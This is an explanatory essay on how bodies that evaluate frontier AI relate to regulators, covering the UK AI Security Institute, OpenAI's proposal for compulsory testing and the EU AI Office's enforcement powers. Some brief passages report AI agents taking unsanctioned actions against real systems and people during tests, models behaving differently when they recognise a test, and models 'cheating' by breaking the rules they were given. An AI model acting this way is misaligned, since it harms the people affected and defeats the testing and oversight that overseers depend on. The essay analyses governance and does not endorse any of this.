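# Special-purpose bodies for evaluating frontier AI and their relation to general-purpose regulators

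## What separates a special-purpose evaluation body from a general-purpose regulator

Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical organisations to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and within a year *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such organisations. An evaluation body is an organisation, public or private, whose main task is this sort of testing.

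Most evaluation bodies cannot order a company to do anything. The power to order, forbid and fine lies mostly with general-purpose regulators, which are permanent authorities with legal powers over many firms or risks, such as a data protection authority or a consumer protection agency. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at places that host no leading AI developer and found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its own findings. Whether this is a sensible division of labour or a gap in oversight depends on what a test can establish and what a regulator adds to it.

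### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and nobody fully knows what these models can do before testing them. "General-purpose" here describes the model, which can write, program and answer questions about biology, whereas an older system might only screen job applications. In a passage of the Bletchley Declaration that Araujo and colleagues quote, the governments that signed it at the British AI summit in November 2023 attributed the models' risks partly to the fact that their capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

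The frontier is hard to define exactly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold for size or computing power, and lets the boundary move with the tools and permissions a model is given. California's Senate Bill 53 instead counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

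A rule that covers models above a computing threshold is easy for a lawyer to apply, but computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. A rule that covers models with certain capabilities tracks danger better, but someone must test a model for those capabilities before anyone knows whether the rule covers it.

### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped write, describes the common kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, useful for comparing models. A harmful-capability evaluation tests for dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for inputs that bypass the model's safety restrictions.

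An evaluation body produces evidence that depends on how the test was run. A finding might be that the model completed a certain number of tasks with a given set of tools and number of attempts, and that testers broke its safeguards after a certain number of hours. Bengio and colleagues list the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that affect the outcome. They also report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

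General-purpose models are harder to evaluate than tools built for one task. If a tool only screens job applicants, a tester knows what to check. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that general-purpose systems are difficult to evaluate reliably because they have no specific task. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that scores can be inflated and that test environments can differ materially from the real world.

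A model that completes a dangerous task under test has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the time, access and methods they had. Bengio and colleagues state that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. Findings also go out of date as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. A sound conclusion may mislead "within days or weeks", according to Brundage and colleagues, who propose attaching validity conditions to each finding and retiring it automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

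### Why a result is not yet a decision

Suppose an evaluation body finds that a new model, unaided, breaks into a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. Should the developer release the model?

The number is not enough to decide that. Someone has to judge whether the simulated network resembles real ones, whether the safeguards in the finished product would stop an attacker, and how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. These are hard questions, but they are still questions of fact. The next question, how much of the remaining risk to accept in return for the benefits and on whose behalf, is of a different kind, and no test measures the answer.

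A risk threshold is the limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and practices, and some consider only marginal risk, which is the risk added to what existing models and technologies already pose. Two honest developers with the same test result can therefore reach different decisions about whether to accept a risk. No established mechanism exists for checking such a decision before release.

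*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, identifies a further gap between tests and deployment decisions. Many tests cover only the model, but a deployment decision concerns the whole system, including the controls that limit what a failure can do. A model with access to a bank account poses different risks from the same model without it. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) illustrates the point with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and observe the same accuracy. One has evidence that others can verify and trace to the system, while the other has no comparison group and no systematic record of when doctors overrode the AI. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using it.

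*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report tests, would link results to decisions in advance by having authors state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which action. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards. Somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but they do so when choosing the triggers rather than after seeing the results.

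Another difference is authority, which the political scientists Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020) define as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. Skill at testing AI does not give a body this authority. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing more than others by itself entitles someone to rule them, and Rost (2026) takes up the term in discussing AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A legislature may still give one body both the testing facilities and the power to decide. Findings also matter without legal force, because companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make consequential choices about releases.

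### Two types of jurisdiction

Scholars of local government have long disagreed about whether to bundle public tasks in one authority or split them among many. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, Hooghe and Marks (2003) drew on this debate, and on research into federalism and international organisations, to describe two ways of spreading power away from a central state, which they call Type I and Type II. A city council is an example of Type I, and a water district, a local board that supplies water and does little else, is an example of Type II.

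Special-purpose and general-purpose bodies differ in how many tasks they have. A city council handles roads, parks, planning and much else, while a water district has one task. Water districts are among the American "special districts", whose number rose from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002. Of these districts, 91 per cent performed a single function.

General-purpose and special-purpose bodies also differ in membership. A resident belongs to one city, inside one state, inside one country, an arrangement Hooghe and Marks compare to a Russian doll. A special-purpose body such as a water district can cross city limits, and the same household may also fall within a fire district and a hospital district. Metropolitan Houston had 665 special districts in 1992.

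General-purpose governments exist at only a few levels, typically local, intermediate and central, while task-specific bodies can operate at any scale that suits the problem, from a stretch of river to the whole planet.

Finally, governments build city councils to last, and reforms usually shift tasks between existing councils without abolishing any. Governments create task-specific bodies when a need appears and can close them when it passes. As evidence, Hooghe and Marks cite the fact that of 1,063 international organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 remained a decade later. By contrast, two-thirds of the American federal agencies of 1923 were still active fifty years later. But many federal agencies also have narrow tasks, so a narrow task cannot fully explain why a body closes early.

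According to the paper, a country might want both types because they make coordination manageable in different ways. When one authority's choices affect another's, the two must negotiate, and negotiating becomes much harder as more parties join. General-purpose government limits this difficulty by having few authorities, while task-specific government divides tasks where they affect each other least, so that each body can mostly ignore the others. The organisation theorist Herbert Simon called structures of this kind "nearly decomposable".

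This condition needs the most attention for AI. Street lighting and water supply can run for years with little contact, but testing a model and deciding on its release are much more closely connected, because the test result is the main thing the decision-maker needs. Putting the two tasks in separate institutions does not remove the work of coordinating them.

A body with a narrow task can still have strong powers. Special districts depend on general-purpose government for their legal existence, yet some hold coercive power. Some levy taxes and others do not, and in the early 1980s California alone had 206 statutes enabling 55 varieties of them. If an evaluation body has a narrow task and no powers, those are separate limits, and a legislature could change either without changing the other.

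### How far the analogy holds

Hooghe and Marks wrote about the government of territories and communities, so their typology applies to AI bodies only by analogy. An evaluation body deals with companies and models, not residents. The paper defines governance as "binding decision making in the public sphere", which strictly excludes a tester that can only publish or advise. A testing unit inside a ministry is also hard to classify, because it has a specific task but is part of a general-purpose government and has no jurisdiction of its own.

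Nobody seems to have applied the typology in print to bodies that test AI. Rost comes closest, likening a task-limited governing role for a superintelligent AI to Type II, but in that hypothetical case the AI does the governing instead of being evaluated. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) consider the related question of whether international AI governance should centre on one organisation or be spread across several.

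The typology also has critics within political science. *Unravelling multi-level governance systems*, an article in a British politics journal, faults Hooghe and Marks for tending to treat scale and community as substitutes. It argues that whether many task-specific organisations exist at one level is a separate question from the levels at which people form political communities. For AI bodies, too, it is safer to treat the typology's features as separate choices, because a tester can be narrow and permanent, or broad and temporary.

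### Two meanings of "general-purpose regulator"

The phrase "general-purpose regulator" covers two different kinds of institution. The first is an existing authority with a wide remit that includes AI among many other things. This is the usual case. Four in five of the institutions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes how, for years before ChatGPT, regulators applied existing rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to task-specific systems.

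A general-purpose regulator can also mean a single regulator for all AI. The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019 (Stix, 2021, *Foundations for the Future*), but the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act did not provide for a single supervisory agency. Such a regulator would have a broader remit than a team that tests only frontier models, but a narrower one than a consumer protection agency that also covers toys and loans.

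The difference matters when someone proposes to "leave it to the regulator". An existing authority already has powers, staff and legal habits, though it formed them for other problems, while a single AI regulator would have to acquire them. Stix, whose main subject is founding new institutions, argues that building one from scratch may be quicker and cheaper than remaking an old one, but warns that new institutions are hard to change once established.

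"General-purpose" can describe a regulator's remit or the AI it oversees, and a regulator of general-purpose AI may itself have a narrow remit. For example, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has a far narrower remit than a consumer protection agency.

### Safety functions and legal forms

Arguments about who should "oversee" AI often run together jobs that different institutions could do. Eight of them matter here:

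- Developing test methods: designing the tasks, the scoring and the techniques for drawing out what a model can do.
- Testing models: applying those methods to a particular model and reporting the result.
- Setting standards: laying down what counts as a proper test or an adequate safeguard, either as guidance or as a binding rule.
- Demanding information: requiring a developer to hand over documents, results or access to a model.
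- Permitting or stopping release: allowing, delaying or forbidding a launch. Legal power to delay or forbid it is a veto.
- Investigating incidents: establishing what happened after a model caused harm or nearly did.
- Imposing sanctions: fining a developer, for instance, or withdrawing its licence.
- Advising government: explaining to ministers and other agencies what the evidence means for policy.

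A body needs legal authority to make a company provide information, delay its plans or pay a fine, because the company could otherwise refuse. It can do much of its other work with the company's consent, though an investigation will make little progress if the company withholds its records. Other authors classify these bodies differently. Araujo and colleagues identify three core functions of the first AI safety institutes (research, standards and cooperation), with testing central to all of them. Stix sorts possible institutions into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators.

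The functions can also conflict within one organisation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluation body, published an account of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A tester that investigates such an event is examining its own conduct, which is one reason it matters whom an evaluation body must answer to.

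There are fewer legal forms for these bodies than functions they can perform. A minister can usually create, redirect or close a unit of a ministry, such as AISI, without new legislation. An act of the legislature creates a statutory agency and defines its duties and powers. An industry funds a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. A licensed verifier is a private organisation that the state authorises to audit or certify developers. A temporary task force does a limited job and then dissolves or becomes another kind of body.

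Real bodies do not always fit one category. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, note that the United States placed its institute inside a standards agency, while Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. Brundage and colleagues propose a combination in which private auditors inspect developers and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" holds the auditors to government-approved standards, with power to revoke their accreditation. A body's form can also change quickly. British ministers announced a task force in April 2023 and by that November were presenting it as an institute.

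## A specialist evaluator that tests models but cannot stop them

Britain, the United States and Japan began with the simplest division of labour. A small public body tests frontier models and reports what it finds, and the developer decides whether to release them. The body cannot block a release or fine anyone. There is a reasonable case for withholding these powers deliberately, even though the result can look like an unfinished regulator.

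### Why a tester might do better without powers

A good test needs the developer's help. The tester may want the model weeks before release, a version with some safeguards switched off, and engineers who can explain odd results. If the tester can also fine the company or stop the launch, any bad result could be used against the company, so its lawyers have a reason to hand over only what the law requires. The company has less to fear from a tester that can only report its findings. A government tester may also have something to offer in return. OpenAI's policy blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the assets that no private company can replicate.

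Araujo and colleagues explain the cooperation differently. They think being part of government probably helped the early institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. If they are right, developers cooperate with a tester that has no power over them partly because the government behind it could regulate them, and they might cooperate less once they no longer expect legislation. British experience cannot show which explanation is right, because developers there have simultaneously faced a tester that could not punish them and a government that might legislate.

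The case also rests on hiring. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. Regulators move slowly because an authority that hands out penalties or public money has to follow procedures that keep it fair. Araujo and colleagues argue that the early institutes avoided much of this burden by sticking to a few technical functions, which let them stay small and recruit well-known researchers. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on methods for making AI systems safe through debate. But a legislature can let any body hire quickly, with or without a veto, so this argument supports special staffing rules more than weak powers.

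Finally, a tester without a veto can keep its findings separate from the decision about how to act on them. Officials who only reported on a model have less reason to play down later evidence that it is dangerous than officials who approved it, and the minister or company that accepted the risk has to answer for that decision. How well this works depends on who directs the tester, and the British record on this is mixed.

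### How AISI works

AISI spent its first years as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and cabinet.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup" inside government. Its American counterpart is much smaller. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed funding of £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one, which then had about a dozen staff. The American body later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026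 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The funding gap has lasted. At the end of November 2026, the Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The British figure may rise further, because HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, though it did not say over how many years.

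AISI needs access to models to test them. Major developers give it access before deployment under voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reported in October 2026 in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In the same article, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No law requires developers to sign these agreements, and earlier that autumn AISI had lacked access to some new American models.

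AISI's staff then have to decide what to look for. Araujo and colleagues list four questions from the institute's early evaluations:

- Could the model help someone carry out a cyberattack?
- Does it have expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse?
- Can it act on its own, over many steps, in ways that people would struggle to control?
- Can users get round its safeguards?

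Testing a model's abilities requires a different set-up from testing its safeguards. Refusals get in the way when testers are trying to draw out the most a model can do, but to test safeguards they need the version customers will use, with its refusals in place. AISI built a software framework called Inspect to run its tests and released it as open source, so developers and other governments can use it too.

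AISI says it informs policymakers, works with developers and shares findings with allied governments, and it publishes some of its research. In one published comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

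A tester without a veto can still provide useful warning. If open models follow closed ones by about half a year, testing a new closed model gives a government several months' notice before a similar ability becomes available to anyone with the hardware to run it. Hospitals and banks can use those months to fix their systems, whatever the developer decides about release. The half-year estimate covers only cyber abilities, and the warning will shrink if the gap keeps narrowing.

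AISI has also published experiments in *Science* on how AI models persuade people, and research on what it calls "cheating", when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks rules it was given. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models grow more capable.

Ministers have kept some control over what AISI studies. When the institute began in November 2023, its stated aim covered harms ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, working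 with the Home Office. Ministers therefore decided which harms the institute would test for, though these changes do not show that they altered any test results.

AISI's staff also advise the decision-makers who use their findings. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, which runs the government's overall AI strategy, including its plans for growth (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A joint appointment gets technical evidence to decision-makers quickly, but it also brings the evaluator closer to politics. The separation between AISI's findings and the government's decisions depends on good practice, because no statute requires it.

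### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could attack a simulated network without help. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Long tests of this sort measure whether a model can complete a long attack, which single puzzles cannot measure. A model that is good at finding one flaw in one program may still get lost halfway through a real intrusion, because finishing requires it to keep track of what it has learned, recover from mistakes and carry on.

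But ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model can complete this attack. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to about 65 per cent. A tester with time for only three attempts might well have reported no completed attack, since a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of failing all three.

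The length of the task also makes the result sensitive to small improvements. Suppose, as a simplification, that every step has the same, independent chance of success. A model that finishes 30 per cent of attempts would then succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent it would finish about one attempt in ten, and at 98 per cent about half. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic suggests that a modest update could turn an occasional success into a frequent one.

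The result had no automatic consequences. AISI could tell Anthropic, ministers and the public what the model had done, but Anthropic still decided who could use it.

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and trace all three to the process that led to the British AI summit of November 2023. They describe the institutes as technical government bodies focused on the safety of advanced AI, and say they had no general responsibility for AI policy, no complex bureaucracy and no regulatory powers.

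The bodies called "AI safety institutes" differed widely in how they divided their effort among research, standards and cooperation, so the name is a poor guide to how much testing one can do. By autumn 2024 only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. It was also exploring "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American institute had drafted guidance for developers on managing the risk of misuse. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its foreign partners' evaluations. Cooperation took the form of summits, agreements between institutes and an international network, which governments launched in Seoul in May 2024.

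The study reports that two groups of critics objected to the institutes' narrow focus. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that developers can game tests, that the tests neglect bias and fairness, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a school or a hospital. Other critics, mostly American interest groups, thought any focus on safety would hold back innovation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities and the reasons for them. That would make the institutes' choices easier to dispute, but it would not satisfy a critic who thinks testing is the wrong method.

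Duplication was another weakness. International standards organisations already write technical standards, and each new institute that runs general safety tests adds less than the one before. The study proposes that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, could focus on overseeing computing power because they have important roles in making computer chips. One difficulty the study raises is how specialised institutes will share information about a model if one only does research and another sits inside a regulator. A developer that trusts a tester because the tester has no power to punish anyone may trust it less if the tester's findings go to a foreign body with that power.

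The last weakness was closeness to industry. An institute that depends on voluntary access has to keep developers willing to cooperate, and Araujo and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. This risk comes with the cooperation that makes the model attractive. They finished the study in October 2024, when the oldest institutes were less than a year old, so it is better evidence of how governments designed these bodies than of how well the design has worked.

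### Putting AISI into law

British ministers had planned to give AISI a firmer legal position. After Labour won the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told technology executives that a forthcoming AI bill would focus on large language models. According to Jackson, the bill would also have made the institute an "arm's length government body". Ministers fund such a body and set its broad purpose but do not run it day to day.

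Parliament could have passed a statute that protected AISI from sudden changes of direction but left every release decision with the developer. It could also have given AISI powers to obtain information, but no further powers.

The practical value of a statute became clearer in July 2026, when the Prime Minister moved AISI between departments in a wider Whitehall reshuffle. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Being easy for ministers to rearrange is also a weakness when a body's main asset is a hundred people whom AI companies would like to hire.

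The bill never came, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary from September 2026, found no movement on it under Burnham either. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced one to prohibit artificial superintelligence and monitor what might lead to it, which is a different aim from putting an existing evaluator into law. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November 2026, but it lacked government support and, according to the commentary, was unlikely to go much further.

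The government has preferred smaller measures. In October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that many details were still unsettled. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that the plans contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

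At the end of November, the government was still relying on requests. After AISI wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing risks, 10 Downing Street issued *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which reports that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. In an exchange with MPs, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister named independent verification as one of four principles for an international agreement and suggested that experts might work inside the AI companies. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation, and they had not yet changed what AISI could require.

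### OpenAI's compulsory test

In the United States, OpenAI has proposed making testing compulsory without giving the testing centre a veto. It published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same week as a White House executive order that relied on voluntary testing. The centre would test OpenAI's own models, so the company has an interest in the details.

Under the blueprint, Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it its own funding and legal authority. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI could hire quickly under rules like those Congress wrote for its semiconductor programme, and AI researchers could join temporarily. Defence and scientific agencies would lend it staff and data, and it would have access to computers cleared for classified work.

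Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release, but only once CAISI had enough skill and capacity. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remained in the finished product. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

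CAISI would also have a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else it needed, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that safety testing should not delay releases indefinitely, particularly for companies that release improved versions often. Clear thresholds would determine which new versions needed a fresh test.

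Several other provisions would put pressure on developers. Companies would remain liable for severe harms. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review the leading developers, including AI systems that a company uses only internally. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model untested after a missed deadline could apparently sell it to the public but not to the government, unless another recognised evaluator had examined it. A company with federal customers would therefore still want the test finished.

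Under AISI's arrangements, a developer can decline a test and control whether the result becomes public. The blueprint would remove both powers but still let the developer go ahead with a model despite a bad result. It would therefore lose some of the goodwill that voluntary testing is supposed to win, but a company would have less to fear from a bad result than if the evaluator could block the model.

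### How far a compulsory test binds

Sixteen days later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision reply that borrows the blueprint's title. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A well-staffed centre would test every model on time. The rule would weaken as the centre's workload grew, because an overloaded centre would miss deadlines and the models it had not tested in time would go on sale.

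Khan also doubts that a test without a veto does much to hold back a release, even when it happens on time. A developer that disagrees with the findings can release the model and publish its reasons. The only remaining checks are embarrassment beforehand and liability afterwards. She thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, since a lawsuit does not undo a biological attack. The design's one real merit, in her view, is that no single government censor stands between a company and its customers.

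Money alone would not solve the capacity problem. Khan reports that a draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the allocation that the Associated Press later reported. Running tests takes little computing power compared with training a model, so she expects most of the money to go to experts and classified computing facilities. Quick hiring does not close the gap between government and industry pay. Most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies being tested, so Khan wants rules on recusal and cooling-off periods, which the blueprint leaves out.

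The centre would also lack some of the methods it needs. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of human control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI wants CAISI to treat measuring self-improvement as urgent. Under the blueprint, the centre would develop such measures with the companies it tests. Khan thinks whoever defines the measure largely defines what counts as dangerous, so she proposes that the public body keep final authorship and publish its methods.

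Suppose the law requires a hypothetical centre to test 30 releases a year, six from each of five developers. Each test occupies one team for six weeks, and a team works 48 weeks a year, so each team can complete eight tests and three teams can complete 24. If the releases are spread evenly and every model that misses its deadline goes on sale, then 6 of the 30, or 20 per cent, are released untested once the queue has built up. In general, the untested share is one minus the number of tests the centre can complete divided by the number of releases.

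| Releases per year | Weeks per test | Teams | Tests possible per year | Share released untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 3 | 18 | 40% |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 60% |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 20% |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 0% |

Doubling the number of releases triples the untested share if the centre stays the same size. Doubling the number of teams as well only returns the share to its original level. The centre can also shorten its tests, but that usually means fewer attempts, and a model that succeeds three times in ten can easily fail three times in a row. The centre might therefore miss dangerous abilities even if it meets every deadline.

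The last row of the table looks safe only because the releases are evenly spaced. Releases can cluster, because AI companies compete and one launch can prompt another. Suppose the legal deadline is eight weeks and all five developers submit a model in the same week. Four teams finish four tests in week six. The fifth test cannot start until then and finishes in week twelve, so the fifth model goes on sale before its test is finished, even if the teams have nothing to do for the following month. A developer that wanted to avoid a test could submit its model in a busy week or delay supplying documents. The blueprint does not specify when the deadline period starts. A statute could start it only once the centre has everything it needs.

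Khan suggests that when the centre misses a deadline, it should get a time-limited extension instead of the model being released automatically. In the crowded week, a four-week extension would be enough for the fifth test. It would help much less if the centre were permanently too small. With three teams and 30 releases, six models are left over each year, and testing them would take all three teams another twelve weeks. The backlog would grow by about twelve weeks of work every year until the extensions ran out. Congress would then have to pay for more teams, require fewer tests, or accept that some models are released untested.

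## Evaluation inside a regulator with legal powers

Under both the British arrangement and OpenAI's blueprint, a developer can release a model despite a bad test result. In the European Union, by contrast, frontier evaluators work in the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order its developer to make it safer, take it off the European market and fine the developer.

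### What powers add to a test

A developer often fixes a problem that a test reveals, because a dangerous product is bad for business. But if the fix would delay a launch while a rival releases its own model, the developer has a strong reason to decide that the risk is tolerable. A regulator that can order the delay does not have to rely on the developer's willingness to accept it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI by whether anyone can find out what a developer did, make it justify its actions and impose consequences. He gives his top mark for accountability, which requires all three, to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its regulation of medical devices that use AI. The FDA reviews these devices before sale and can recall them afterwards. But the ratings are one analyst's judgement, and most of the about 1,250 devices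 the FDA has authorised are narrow tools whose performance its reviewers can still assess.

Legal powers can also improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, ask whether the FDA's way of licensing medicines would suit frontier AI. They point out that the agency can dictate how companies run trials because companies need results that it will accept. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the agency because much of their future profit depends on products still awaiting approval. AI developers might have a similar reason to behave well, since they replace their models every few months.

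Legal powers could help a regulator get tests done even if, as some argue, developers are more open with a tester that cannot punish them. A company facing a regulator will run the tests the regulator demands but may volunteer nothing else. Powers therefore help most when the regulator knows what to ask for, and it may not know when a danger is new.

Giving one authority both the job of testing and the power to act on the results also makes it clearer whom to blame after a disaster. When the two roles are separate, the tester can say that it gave a warning, and the decision-maker can say that the warning was unclear.

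A regulator with legal powers must also follow rules on how it uses them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings against it. The company can see every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file unredacted, apart from the Commission's internal papers. No British statute gives a developer comparable rights against AISI, although the developer could lose customers after a damaging public report.

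### From a warning to a fine

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates "providers", companies that develop a general-purpose model and offer it in Europe. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act classes the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also test the models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

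A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under *Article 68* of the Act, its members must have up-to-date expertise in AI and be independent of every AI provider. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model's risks. The Commission's powers then run from mild to severe:

1. **Dialogue.** The Office may first discuss a provider's internal tests and safeguards with it.
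2. **Information.** Under *Article 91* in the Commission's current text of the Act, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The panel can ask the Commission to send one.
3. **Evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, the Office may test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.
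4. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission may order a provider to comply with the Act or to add safeguards. It may also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fines.** Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, disobeying an order and refusing access to a model. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for refusing access without first proving that the model is dangerous.

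The implementing regulation covers access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the systems that run it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how officials test its model.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds, on first examination, that the provider has broken the Act. A test showing that a model is dangerous would therefore not be enough for such a ban if the provider appeared to have followed the rules.

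### Who does the testing

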